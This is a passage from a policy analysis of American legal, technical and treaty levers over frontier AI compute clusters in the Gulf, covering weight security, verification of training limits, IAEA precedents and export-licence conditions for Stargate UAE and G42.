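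The CLOUD Act covers American companies' records abroad, so investigators could, usually with a court order, inspect Oracle's records from Abu Dhabi without asking the UAE, as long as Oracle could still access them. They could use an ordinary warrant or subpoena for records that OpenAI held itself. These legal orders would not stop a computation, and records that only G42 held would be much harder to get. Core42's data centers in Texas and New York give American courts some power over the company, but a dispute over files in Abu Dhabi could last for months. If Emirati law forbade disclosure, the company would have to break either that law or American law.

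The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law whose main powers Congress has to renew periodically, lets the president require companies to prioritize government orders. The Biden administration also used it in 2023 to demand information about large training runs. The law is better suited to making a company produce something than to making it stop, and an order under it would not bind an Emirati landlord. But if OpenAI had to abandon its Abu Dhabi cluster, the president might be able to use the law to give an urgent government project priority access to an American cloud company's chips.

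### What takes months or years

The Commerce Department can suspend or revoke an export approval if the holder breaks its security or reporting conditions, which stops further shipments. If Core42 became a US company to keep its approval after April 2027, US officials could give it orders more directly, as they did with Anthropic. They would still need the UAE's permission to enter the data center.

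Cutting off spare parts would do little at first to disable a seized cluster. Meta's largest Llama 3 run used about 16,000 chips, and roughly half of its unexpected failures came from the chips or their memory. Even if every such fault had ruined a chip, the cluster would have lost only about 9% of its chips in a year. The new owner of a seized cluster could keep most of it running by moving working parts between servers. Power and cooling failures might be harder to work around, but the UAE could buy much of that equipment outside the United States.

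Software would also keep working without updates from Nvidia and other suppliers, though the cluster would gradually become less secure and less suitable for new models. Nvidia has said that its chips contain no kill switch, so it could not turn them off remotely. An embargo on chips, parts and updates could make a long seizure unprofitable, but a model that officials needed to stop immediately could keep running for months.

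### Protecting weights on someone else's property

Stealing a model's weights takes much less time than carrying out any of these measures. A model with a trillion weights fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a copy could be out of the building before officials in Washington have drafted a letter. So most of the protection has to be in place before the weights arrive.

A company can encrypt the stored weights and keep the keys in the United States, so that servers in Abu Dhabi have to request a key before they can load the model. If each key expires after, say, an hour, OpenAI can make the stored files useless without visiting the site by not renewing it. This would make the cluster less reliable, because a damaged undersea cable or an Iranian attack on the network could also prevent the servers from loading the model.

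Chips need the weights unencrypted while they work, so disk encryption doesn't protect a model that is already running. Recent Nvidia chips have features that shield data in use from the rest of the server, but researchers with physical access have repeatedly broken similar protections, and a host government can get as much physical access as it wants. Guards, cameras, limits on outgoing data and a two-person rule for sensitive work protect well against a bribed technician, but much less well against a government that can replace the guards.

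A host government might also get access to a model without stealing it, by pressing the company to share it. The administration has not published its framework for frontier models, so it is unclear whether the framework bars companies from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). A laboratory under pressure in Abu Dhabi could refuse more easily if it could say that American rules forbid sharing.

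Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, recommends keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies while building secure data centers with the UAE and Saudi Arabia. This division is sensible for weight security. Losing a released model would be serious, but losing an unreleased one could give others capabilities that only its developer has, and the developer may not have finished testing what the model can do. However, this division would not protect unreleased models if laboratories sent copies to Gulf inference sites for reinforcement learning.

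### Whether the bills in Congress would reach Abu Dhabi

The three main AI bills before Congress in December 2026 would probably cover an American company's training run in Abu Dhabi, though this depends largely on whom each bill regulates. They would give Washington no new power over the data center itself. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the bills but doesn't mention clusters abroad.

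The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would help most in an emergency. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The commerce secretary would get it almost as soon as the bill passed, although most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months. An order telling OpenAI's headquarters to cancel its own job would be hard to challenge as an overreach abroad, but an order to G42 would be much easier to challenge because American courts assume that a statute applies only inside the country unless Congress clearly says otherwise. The bill would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could follow an Abu Dhabi run from San Francisco but would need Emirati permission to see the servers.

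The FRONTIER Act is clearer about which developers it covers. Its July text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a frontier developer as an entity in "interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It sets no condition on where the training takes place. Even at 20% of their rated speed, the chips in the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi would pass that threshold in about 23 days. The text also classes unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their exfiltration, as a critical safety incident, which would include the theft of weights from a cluster in Abu Dhabi. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues find it the least prescriptive of the three.

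Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That could keep a model trained in Abu Dhabi off the American market, but a model can do harm before its release, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed.

An earlier bill addresses the problem more directly by requiring companies to be able to shut their systems down. When the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu announced it in July 2026, it complained that Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes what appears to be the same bill, under which the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown. Requiring companies to build a shutdown mechanism in advance would be more useful abroad than giving the government another power to send letters, provided the requirement covered every site where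 a company runs its models.

### Dependence and advance consent

Supporters of the Gulf projects can reply that an open refusal is unlikely because American engineers would run the cluster and the UAE needs American chips, software and military protection. The two governments would also want the same thing in many emergencies. For example, no ruler would be eager to keep running a model that had started attacking computer networks, especially from his own country.

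This argument is good for accidents, but it is less convincing when the host has something to gain from the model or suspects that Washington's safety concern is a pretext. American staff also provide less assurance than they seem to, because those in Abu Dhabi have to obey Emirati police. An engineer given conflicting orders by Washington and Abu Dhabi would risk prison by following either. Engineers in California are safer, but they depend on their connection to the cluster. A host that knew how badly OpenAI needed the cluster back could also use the emergency to bargain.

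The June order may also have made cooperation harder to get. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. They advise such countries to negotiate access guarantees and run more AI on their own infrastructure. A Gulf government that took this advice would want a cluster that the US government could not switch off.

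The United States and the UAE could agree on emergency access in advance, as the United States and Liberia did for ship searches in 2004. Under that agreement, the United States may ask to board a Liberian-flagged ship that it suspects of carrying weapons of mass destruction. If Liberia doesn't answer within two hours of acknowledging the request, American forces may treat the silence as consent. A similar clause for Abu Dhabi could specify who may invoke it, how long the UAE has to answer and what American inspectors may do once inside. It could also settle whose law governs weights produced there, a question Marks finds unresolved in Saudi Arabia.

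The comparison with boarding ships fails on physical access. The US Navy can board a suspicious ship in international waters, but Emirati guards could keep American inspectors out of a data center. Advance consent would prevent delays caused by confusion and make a refusal an open breach of an agreement, which the UAE would have reason to avoid. It would not get inspectors inside if the UAE refused anyway. The UAE's consent would be more dependable if it also covered remote shutdown and expiring keys, which OpenAI would need to install before the cluster held anything worth taking.

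## Verifying an international AI agreement at Gulf sites

Treaty inspectors would need Emirati permission to enter the Abu Dhabi campus, as American officials would in an emergency, but governments could agree on the terms of inspection years ahead. No such treaty exists yet, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the international proposals as conceptual or at an early stage of negotiation. If the United States, China and others did agree to limit frontier AI, inspectors could easily locate a gigawatt campus and fairly easily count its chips. Proving what the chips were computing would be much harder, whether in Texas or Abu Dhabi. A Gulf site adds further difficulties because the host government must admit the inspectors and the landlord and tenant answer to different governments.

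### What an agreement could limit

An agreement could cap the number of AI chips in a country, cap the computation in a single training run, or ban certain uses. A cap on chips is the simplest to check, because inspectors only have to count them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists more ambitious rules, such as testing frontier models for dangerous abilities before wide release, or halting work on a model whose risks nobody can manage. To check rules like these, inspectors have to establish which models, data and code the chips used.

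Baker and colleagues describe verification methods for jobs that occupy thousands of top chips for months. These methods would do little to stop a government from reading its population's text messages, which takes far fewer chips than frontier training.

Proposed limits on a single training run differ by a factor of a thousand. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals to ban runs above thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The table applies that range to the full 1 GW of Stargate UAE, again assuming chips achieve 20% of their rated speed. The last two columns describe a slower violation, in which someone sets aside a smaller number of chips for a year.

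| Limit on one run (operations) | Time for the whole cluster to reach it | H100-equivalents that would reach it in a year | Their power, with cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 29 days | 158,000 | 110 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 3 days | 16,000 | 11 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 7 hours | 1,600 | 1.1 MW |
| 10²⁴ | 41 minutes | 160 | 0.1 MW |

A limit of 10²⁷ is far easier to police than a limit of 10²⁴, which a violator could exceed with little more than a shipping container of chips. But the limits may have to fall over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same level of ability with less computing.

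### Finding data centers from outside

Satellite images already reveal large data centers without anyone's permission, mainly through their cooling equipment, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* uses to estimate power. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite detection is reliable above about 10 MW. An image classifier they cite found every data center above that size in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. At 1 MW, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket.

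The Abu Dhabi campus is far above 10 MW, and outsiders have known where it is for some time. Splitting it into 100 MW sites wouldn't hide it either. Building the halls underground would hide their number and contents, but analysts could still estimate the total power from the cooling equipment on the surface. If the UAE had declared a 100 MW hall and the cooling plant could handle 150 MW, inspectors would know to ask about the difference.

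Small data centers may be harder to spot in the Gulf than elsewhere. In most countries, a cluster of cooling towers beside a small building is a strong sign of a data center. But Gulf cities have many district cooling plants, which send chilled water to whole neighborhoods and look much the same from above, so an analyst would have to rule these out.

Electricity records could help with verification, because a data center draws nearly constant power day and night. But the Gulf has many aluminum smelters and some other heavy industry that draw power the same way. The host government also controls the utilities that own the records, so in a dispute inspectors would be checking the government's declaration against its own meters.

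A violator could also stay below the satellite threshold by splitting training across many small sites. The 110 MW needed to pass 10²⁷ FLOP in a year would fit in a dozen sites of about 9 MW each. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect split training runs to be practical for a cheating state, even if they cost 30% more. They recommend tracking chips from the factory onward instead of relying on searches for secret buildings.

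### Following and counting the chips

Chips are easier to track than most things a treaty might control. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps in making AI chips are each carried out by only one to three companies, while each sensitive nuclear product has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The UAE makes no advanced chips. The slow violation of a 10²⁷ limit would take about 64,000 GB300s, nearly two thirds of G42's yearly quota, and Nvidia would notice if a buyer couldn't account for that many.

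Existing chips are a bigger gap. Koopmanschap and Barten find that researchers can use public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner. They think researchers could trace much of the rest with more work, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for. License-free access has also removed one source of records in the UAE, so an agreement should require sellers to report their shipments there.

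Once governments have declared their sites, inspectors can count chips without new technology. Scher and Thiergart describe a registry of chips, visits to check a random sample, and cameras to check that no chips leave between visits. The sample can be small. If G42 had secretly moved 8% of its servers out of the 1 GW cluster, enough for the slow violation, inspectors who checked 36 servers at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. They would have to test that each server was real and working, because an empty cabinet with blinking lights would pass a quick visual check.

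Spreading chips across many sites makes counting them more work but not much less reliable. An owner could truck servers from a site inspected on Monday to one due for inspection on Wednesday, so inspectors would need to visit all the sites at once, seal the servers or record each chip's serial number. Each site also needs its own cameras and access agreement.

Underground sites are harder to verify if they also hold military systems, an arrangement Emirati officials have reportedly considered. Inspectors can count the chips in the hall they are shown but not those in rooms they can't enter, and governments are reluctant to open rooms that hold military data. Arms inspectors have dealt with similar problems by letting the host cover sensitive equipment while they take agreed measurements, but keeping military systems at a separate site would be simpler.

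Chips that report their own location could reduce the need for visits. Each chip would answer signals from servers in known places, and the delay would show roughly how far away it was. In late 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought a version secure enough for a treaty was at least two years away. The difficulty is protecting the secret key each chip uses to prove its identity, because anyone who extracts it can make another machine impersonate the chip. A host government with unlimited physical access to the chips has the best chance of doing so.

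### Checking what the chips compute

Inspectors can enforce a cap on chips just by counting them. To enforce a limit on training runs, they must also distinguish one huge run from thousands of permitted jobs, and no existing method does this reliably against a government that is trying to cheat.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle do the whole job alone:

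- security features built into the chips, which would log what each chip did
- network taps, which would copy the data passing between chips
- sensors, which would measure the chips' power use and other physical signs
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

They think the three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. The three technical layers could probably be evaded until researchers make substantial progress.

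Ansari's survey of 20 hardware methods reaches a similar conclusion and finds that treaties would depend most on the least mature ones. Counters inside the chip that reliably record its operations would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough. The full gigawatt of capacity in Abu Dhabi should open before then, so its first chips will probably lack these counters.

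Software that recognizes training from power use and network traffic is further along. It has been right 95% of the time in tests where operators cooperated, but Ansari found no systematic test against operators who disguised their work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) addresses that weakness by measuring the electric current into an Nvidia H200 chip, including while it was training but supposedly only serving users. A treaty would need the same kind of check across hundreds of thousands of chips.

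A more direct check is to repeat some of the work. During a training run, the developer gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint, so that it can't change the checkpoints later unnoticed. The inspectors pick a few intervals at random. For each one, they load the starting checkpoint onto their own small cluster, run the declared code on the declared data, and see whether they get the ending checkpoint. A match shows that the declared run happened as described. To check that the site ran no undeclared jobs, inspectors add up the chip-hours in all the declared jobs and compare the total with the chip-hours the site had available.

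That comparison has to be fairly precise, because a run of 10²⁷ operations spread over a year would use 8% of the cluster's capacity, and a run of 10²⁶ only 0.8%. An operator could claim that its chips were running inefficiently and use the rest of their capacity for a secret run. Baker and colleagues say that estimating how efficiently a given job should run is an unsolved problem.

Repeating the work also requires a cluster that both the inspectors and the developer trust, because it would hold the developer's unreleased weights. An American laboratory is unlikely to accept a cluster in a building guarded by the Emirati government. It could send the checkpoints to a cluster in a third country instead, but that would put its weights in one more place.

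*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic only where a data center connects to the outside world. This has some appeal in Abu Dhabi because the equipment would sit at one point and nobody would have to open G42's servers. Inspectors would still have to check the operator's declarations against the record.

Scher and Thiergart favor limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal connections but only a slow connection to the rest of the cluster. The slow connection would be enough for the text that users send and receive, but far too slow for the updates that chips exchange in a large training run. This could physically enforce a commitment to use a campus only for inference. A laboratory could still generate attempts for reinforcement learning there, though loading new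 weights would be slow.

Verification methods that rely on people work less well in the Gulf, where a whistleblower would risk prison and a foreign one could also lose residency. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests stationing full-time auditors inside the organizations most likely to break the rules, as American regulators have done at nuclear power plants since 1978. For a training run in Abu Dhabi, an auditor at the tenant's headquarters might learn more than one at the site, and would not need an Emirati visa.

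### A training limit at a campus owned by G42

Suppose that the United States, China and the UAE agree to ban training runs above 10²⁷ operations and create an agency to verify compliance. Suppose also that the 1 GW cluster in Abu Dhabi is finished and an American laboratory rents all of it. G42 owns the buildings and, according to Epoch AI, probably the chips.

The UAE would declare the site, including its buildings, power supply and G42's list of chips. The American government would declare the laboratory's training runs, because the laboratory is subject to American law and the UAE may not know what its tenant is doing. The agency would compare G42's list with Nvidia's sales records.

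Both governments would have to make declarations, because a training run can be split across countries. The laboratory could do 6 × 10²⁶ operations in Abu Dhabi and another 6 × 10²⁶ in Texas on the same model. The run would then exceed the limit of 10²⁷ operations by 20%, even though neither site had exceeded it alone. Inspectors could discover this only by tracking the model from one country to the other.

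Inspectors would need permission from four parties. The UAE would have to issue visas and admit them to the site, G42 would have to open the halls and servers, and the laboratory would have to hand over its logs and checkpoints. The US government would have to allow the handover, because showing controlled technology to a Chinese inspector can count as an export under US export law. At an American-owned site in Texas, the US government could order everyone else to cooperate.

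A violation could take several forms, and the agreement would have to say who is responsible for each:

- The laboratory trains one oversized model and declares it as two smaller ones. The giveaway would be that the second run starts from the weights with which the first one ended. The United States would have to answer for this.
- G42 uses servers that it has reported as broken to train a model of its own. Inspectors might find that the site draws more power than its declared jobs need, or that the broken servers are warm. This would be the UAE's responsibility.
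- The UAE takes over the cluster, or simply stops admitting inspectors. Nobody could then prove that a prohibited run was taking place.

In the last case, the agreement should treat a refusal as a violation in itself. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume the worst when a state won't cooperate. But if the laboratory withholds its logs on Washington's orders, the refusal shouldn't count against the UAE.

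The whole cluster could finish a training run of 10²⁷ operations in 29 days, so a yearly visit would be nearly useless, and the operator could complete a violation during a month-long dispute over access. Permanent cameras and power meters would at least show that the cluster was in use. If they stopped transmitting, the other governments would have about four weeks to respond before a run of that size could finish.

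### How host consent works at the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, has spent decades negotiating access with host governments. Its standard agreements let it inspect places where a country has nuclear material. After Iraq and North Korea ran secret programs despite such agreements, the agency drew up the Additional Protocol in 1997. The protocol adds short-notice visits, access to workshops and laboratories that hold no nuclear material, and a way to investigate suspected undeclared sites. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), 144 states have ratified a version of it.

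The two main Gulf hosts have very different records on nuclear controls. The UAE gave up uranium enrichment, which can produce material for a bomb as well as reactor fuel, in a 2009 agreement with Washington. It has had an Additional Protocol in force since 2010, and IAEA inspectors visit its nuclear power plant. This is good evidence that the UAE will accept intrusive inspections in return for technology it wants.

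Saudi Arabia refused both conditions through more than a decade of talks, and the Trump administration dropped them in the nuclear agreement it signed in July 2026. The agreement should take effect this month, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). It will let the IAEA enter sites at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if its inspectors are already there, but only sites where the two countries work together. *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers, Grossi says* (Murphy, 2026) reports that IAEA chief Rafael Grossi still called the agency's planned powers over enrichment and similar work "very, very similar" to those in the protocol.

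Grossi and the critics are talking about different risks. Strong inspection powers at covered sites help catch a government that diverts material from a declared plant, but they do little to find an undeclared one. An AI agreement modeled on the Saudi deal would have the same gap. Inspectors could count every chip in an American company's data center near Riyadh while a Saudi company's cluster nearby stayed off limits.

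A state can also withdraw its consent to inspections. Iran began applying the Additional Protocol in 2016 under the nuclear deal but stopped in 2021, three years after the United States left the deal. The IAEA could report the loss of access but could not force Iran to readmit its inspectors. War can interrupt inspections too. The agency withdrew its inspectors from Iran after the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025.

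The closest nuclear parallel to Stargate UAE may be an enrichment plant that, according to press reports, the United States might build and run in Saudi Arabia. The plant would be a "black box", whose technology Saudi staff could not examine. The Arms Control Association warns that the kingdom might learn the technology anyway, or seize the plant if relations broke down, and that a regional war could endanger it. An American laboratory's cluster in Abu Dhabi faces much the same risks, except that a thief can copy model weights in minutes, while enrichment technology takes years to master.

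### Chips for peace, or another government to persuade

In 1953 President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech offered the world the benefits of nuclear technology under international controls. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) draws on that speech to argue that the United States and its democratic allies should use their lead in AI to promote its benefits and reduce its dangers. In Belfield's version, an international AI agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and countries without a certificate could not import the most advanced chips.

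Supporters of Gulf clusters can argue that a government asking for half a million chips a year has a strong reason to accept inspections, and that it will be easiest to persuade before the chips arrive. Washington could ask the UAE to promise to admit inspectors under any future agreement. April 2027, when the approval of G42 and Core42 comes up for renewal, would be a natural time to ask. The UAE has already accepted a similar bargain over nuclear power.

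The nuclear record also shows the danger of supplying technology before negotiating inspections. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor, and the United States its heavy water, on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. The July 2026 export rule for the UAE came without any known commitment to treaty inspections.

Opponents can reply that each additional country with a large cluster adds a government that has to sign the agreement. Scher and Thiergart argue more generally that an agreement is easier to reach when fewer countries have enough chips to break it. With 5 GW of computing capacity, the UAE could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in about six days, so the United States and China could hardly leave it out. The UAE could then ask for something in return for signing, such as more chips or a firmer promise of military protection.

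Saudi Arabia's nuclear deal suggests that a state can get better terms by holding out. The kingdom got a possible route to uranium enrichment, which the UAE had given up 17 years earlier. The UAE's 2009 agreement also entitles it to terms no less favorable than those of other countries in the region, so it can seek any concession that Saudi Arabia receives. If both governments hosted large AI clusters, each would have reason to delay agreeing until it saw what the other was offered.

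Both arguments depend on who else could supply the chips. If Washington made demands on its own, a Gulf government might turn to Huawei, which could have far more chips to export by 2030 than it has today. An agreement that included China would close off that alternative, because it would bind the two countries whose companies design nearly all advanced AI chips. A Gulf state that refused to sign could then keep using the chips it already had but would struggle to get new ones. Its ability to hold out would depend on how many chips it had installed before negotiations began, and would shrink as those chips aged.

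## Proposals to build under conditions

The US government controls the supply of the best chips, so it can attach conditions to Gulf clusters without waiting for a treaty. Many people in the debate prefer conditions to a ban or unrestricted building. The conditions they propose mostly make sense in principle but are harder to enforce, particularly in the UAE, where the US government waived chip licenses for the main buyers in July 2026 without publishing the security terms.

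### The bargain proposed in 2025

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy proposed a deal in May 2025. American companies could build some data centers with local partners such as G42, but could not move their largest and most sophisticated operations to the Gulf. Emirati companies would get only enough chips to train models a generation behind the best. In return, the Gulf states would stop investing in Chinese AI and chip companies, pass their own export control laws, keep American technology separate from Chinese technology, and let American companies and officials check how and where the American technology was used.

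The investment condition follows from an existing US rule that bars American investors from financing these Chinese industries. If Gulf funds can finance them and still buy American chips, American investors bear the cost of the ban while China gets the money anyway.

Egan would set conditions by country rather than by project, reserving frontier training for the United States and its closest allies. Other partners would get less powerful computing, with safeguards to stop the UAE and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the United States. Egan would also help partners get useful AI applications, so that fewer of them want their own frontier clusters. Chavez puts more weight on who runs the systems day to day. Chavez would also make access depend partly on intended use, and might refuse it for mass surveillance.

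The Biden administration's diffusion framework set the clearest limit on computing power abroad. An American company with general permission to build in countries like the UAE had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one such country. The demand for matching investment in the United States comes from the Trump administration's deal with the UAE.

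| Condition | Harm it addresses | How a breach would show | Who would enforce it | Cost to the host | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American operators only | Diverted chips; a local rival | Staff lists, administrator accounts | The operator, then the Commerce Department | Less skill and control | Small |
| Largest training runs at home | Theft of unreleased models; host leverage | The laboratory's own records | Commerce | Loses tenants that can fill a whole site | Delay if US power is short |
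| Local companies a generation behind | Rival frontier models | Chip counts, sales records | Commerce, through licenses | Cannot lead in AI | Fewer sales for Nvidia |
| Ceiling on the share abroad | Dependence on one host | Company accounts of chips by country | Commerce | A smaller campus | Fewer sites to choose from |
| Security standards and inspections | Stolen weights; diverted chips | Audits, logs, chip counts | Commerce and outside auditors | Foreign inspectors on its soil | Guards, audits, delays |
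| Matching investment in America | Capital and construction moving abroad | Too few finished megawatts | Commerce, by holding back chips | Money tied up in America | None |
| No investment in Chinese AI | Gulf money helping China catch up | Fund disclosures, company filings | Commerce, by holding back chips | Lost returns, a weaker hedge | None directly |

### Defining the limits

Keeping the largest training runs at home would not keep unreleased models out of the Gulf if laboratories used sites there for reinforcement learning. A better rule would bar the weights of those models from the region, whatever the chips there were used for. Auditors could check compliance at the laboratory's headquarters, using its records of where it sends each copy of the weights.

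A "generation" also needs a definition. If it means a year, a company one generation behind OpenAI would have about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, since OpenAI's computing has been growing about fourfold a year and should reach roughly 7 million by then. One year of G42's reported quota comes to only 250,000. By this crude measure, the quota would leave G42 about 2.4 years behind OpenAI, which is stricter than what Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy asked for. But the quota may no longer apply. Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, describes G42 as free to buy the most advanced processors without limit.

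Even a firm limit on chips only keeps a company behind its rivals, without holding it below a fixed level of ability. Egan cites an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability halves every eight months, so the same chips go 2.8 times as far each year. If the worry is that a Gulf government could train a model capable of serious cyberattacks, this condition would delay that but do little else.

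The 7% ceiling is easier to apply. OpenAI would need about 14 GW of computing in total before it could use the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE. To fill the 5 GW campus, American tenants would need a combined 71 GW or so, which is more than all the world's AI chips use now but which they could plausibly have by the early 2030s. The ceiling would let the campus grow only as fast as its tenants built elsewhere. Of all the conditions, it deals most directly with dependence. It would have to count rented chips as well as owned ones, since OpenAI may own none of the chips it uses in Abu Dhabi.

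Matching investment can be counted in different ways. If MGX paid a tenth of the cost of a 1 GW campus in Texas, the UAE could claim credit for the full gigawatt, while a stricter count would credit it with only 100 MW. The White House's 2025 announcement doesn't settle which method applies.

### Checking once and checking constantly

Officials can check some conditions once, before the chips ship, such as whether a government has passed an export control law or whether a data center in Texas is finished, which would be hard to fake. The removal of Huawei's equipment is nearly as simple to check, but officials should check it again every few years. They need to check a ceiling on computing abroad every few months, which is often enough because a gigawatt of capacity takes time to install.

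Protecting model weights and excluding Chinese customers takes constant work. An annual inspection would probably miss a breach of either condition, because a technician can copy a model in minutes and a front company can open an account at any time.

Chavez also warns of "drift", in which a site outgrows its original approval in small steps. An operator with 100,000 licensed chips adds a few thousand more, then some cooling, then another building, and no single addition is large enough to trigger a review of the whole site. If each addition expanded the site by 5%, it would double in size after 15 additions. The obvious remedy is to require a new review whenever the site's total size passes a set level.

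The Commerce Department may not have the staff for this. Its Bureau of Industry and Security had layoffs and a $20 million budget cut in 2025, according to American Security Project's *The United States’ Precarious AI Strategy in the Middle East*. The group urges Congress to approve close to what the department requested, which would raise the bureau's budget from $171 million to $303 million. The extra $132 million is roughly what a 1 GW site would earn in two days, at the Carnegie report's estimate of $2 billion a month. Chavez also recommends posting AI specialists to important embassies.

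Companies could do more of the checking, as Microsoft does under its agreement with G42. But Microsoft owns shares in G42, so it has reasons to settle problems quietly.

### What the UAE and Saudi Arabia have actually accepted

Neither the US government nor the companies have published the Gulf chip licenses in full, so the table compares the proposals with official statements, outsiders' descriptions of contracts, and press reports.

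| Condition | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| American operators only | Planned for Stargate UAE, but G42 can run chips too | Amazon will run its AI Zone; Humain runs its own Nvidia sites |
| Largest training runs at home | No known limit | No known limit |
| Local companies a generation behind | Reported quota in 2025; no number in the 2026 rule | No known rule, but Humain needs licenses |
| Ceiling on the share abroad | None known | None known |
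| Security standards and inspections | Required of G42 in November 2025; details unpublished | Required of Humain in November 2025; details unpublished |
| Matching investment in America | Promised in May 2025 | Large pledges, but no known one-for-one match |
| No investment in Chinese AI | Agreed to cut AI ties with China; scope unclear | No known limit on state funds |

The Microsoft agreement is the best-documented set of terms. Chavez reports that it requires G42 to check its customers' identities and exclude Chinese customers, and that G42 can face financial penalties. Microsoft has also considered a "vault within a vault", a locked area inside G42's building for the chips and model weights. But the agreement appears to cover only the systems Microsoft operates, and Chavez found no equivalent for Stargate UAE in October 2025.

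Chavez expected the licenses for both countries to ban Chinese technology and staff, and to require activity logs, audits and access for American inspectors. A month later, the Commerce Department set security and reporting requirements but did not disclose them. The Middle East Institute memo, which supports the exports, recommends that the department publish them so that companies know what to build. Critics also want them published, because without the text outsiders cannot tell who inspects, how often, or what happens after a breach. Outsiders also do not know whether the terms restrict use by the police or the military.

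The public July 2026 rule for the UAE contains some real limits. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes it as an approval system for individual organizations. Everyone who receives and uses the chips must be on the approved list, so G42 can't transfer them to an unlisted Emirati company without a license. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) says sellers must still screen buyers, check intended uses and keep records. A legal note on Mondaq adds that companies in the UAE with headquarters in China still need a license for advanced chips.

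But the rule sets no inspection schedule or security standard for the data centers. It leaves the space for G42's and Core42's addresses blank, so it ties the chips to companies rather than particular buildings. The Federal Register notice also approves all UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, with no end date. This approval is hard to reconcile with keeping local users a generation behind.

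Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, reports that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, expects the UAE's new export status to improve AI security and called some commentary on it inaccurate. Publishing the November 2025 requirements and saying whether they still apply would be a good way to support his claim about security.

The UAE promised to cut its AI ties with China, but eight months later the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority invested in the Chinese AI company MiniMax, so the promise looks weak. Either it doesn't cover state investment funds or nobody is enforcing it.

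### After an election, and after delivery

Washington has changed its rules on chips for the Gulf at least four times since October 2023. It issued the July 2026 rule without asking for public comment, which the law allows for export controls, and a later president could reverse it just as quickly. In *Experts Weigh Risks of U.S.-Gulf Alliances in Global AI Race* (Bhakta, 2026), Soliman complains that this uncertainty slows investment. The uncertainty also gives a host less reason to accept expensive conditions, since the next administration may drop them or cut off the chips regardless.

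Contracts and formal agreements tend to last longer. Microsoft's agreement with G42 dates from the Biden administration and remained in place after it ended. The UAE's 2009 nuclear agreement has lasted through three changes of president. Chavez proposes a similar approach for AI, in which an agreement between governments sets the outer limits, a standard American program covers audits and inspections, and company contracts govern daily operations. The audit and inspection program already exists in voluntary form for approved data centers, but Chavez found no sign that any Gulf site had joined. Chavez suggests considering a requirement that large or risky projects join, which seems right for a gigawatt campus.

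A formal agreement doesn't help much if an administration chooses not to enforce it. The American Security Project worries that business deals between Gulf leaders and the Trump family are hindering a full assessment of the security risks. Reports to Congress on inspections and breaches would make lax enforcement easier to spot.

The other problem is that a host needs Washington less once it has the chips. In May 2026, Georgia Adamson of the Institute for Progress said that the United States had approved only a fraction of the chips promised to G42 and that none had arrived. Washington was then in about as strong a position as it could hope for, but it waived the licenses two months later.

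Staged deliveries would preserve more of that strength. The full Stargate UAE cluster needs about 510,000 chips, which could arrive in 15 batches of up to 35,000, each released after an inspection. A host that broke the terms after the third batch would have about a fifth of the chips and would not receive the rest. At one batch a month, deliveries would take 15 months, probably no longer than constructing the buildings. The host would reasonably want a deadline for each inspection, so that officials couldn't leave an expensive building empty. The July rule already gives the government 30 days to decide on new applicants.

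Some conditions would still work after the last chips are delivered. An American laboratory that controls the keys to its models can withhold those keys, and a company with 5% of its computing in the UAE can leave without losing much capacity. Matching investment would help in a way its supporters rarely mention, because Emirati data centers in Texas would be within reach of American courts and sanctions. Inspection rights would weaken most, because the host country controls access to the sites.

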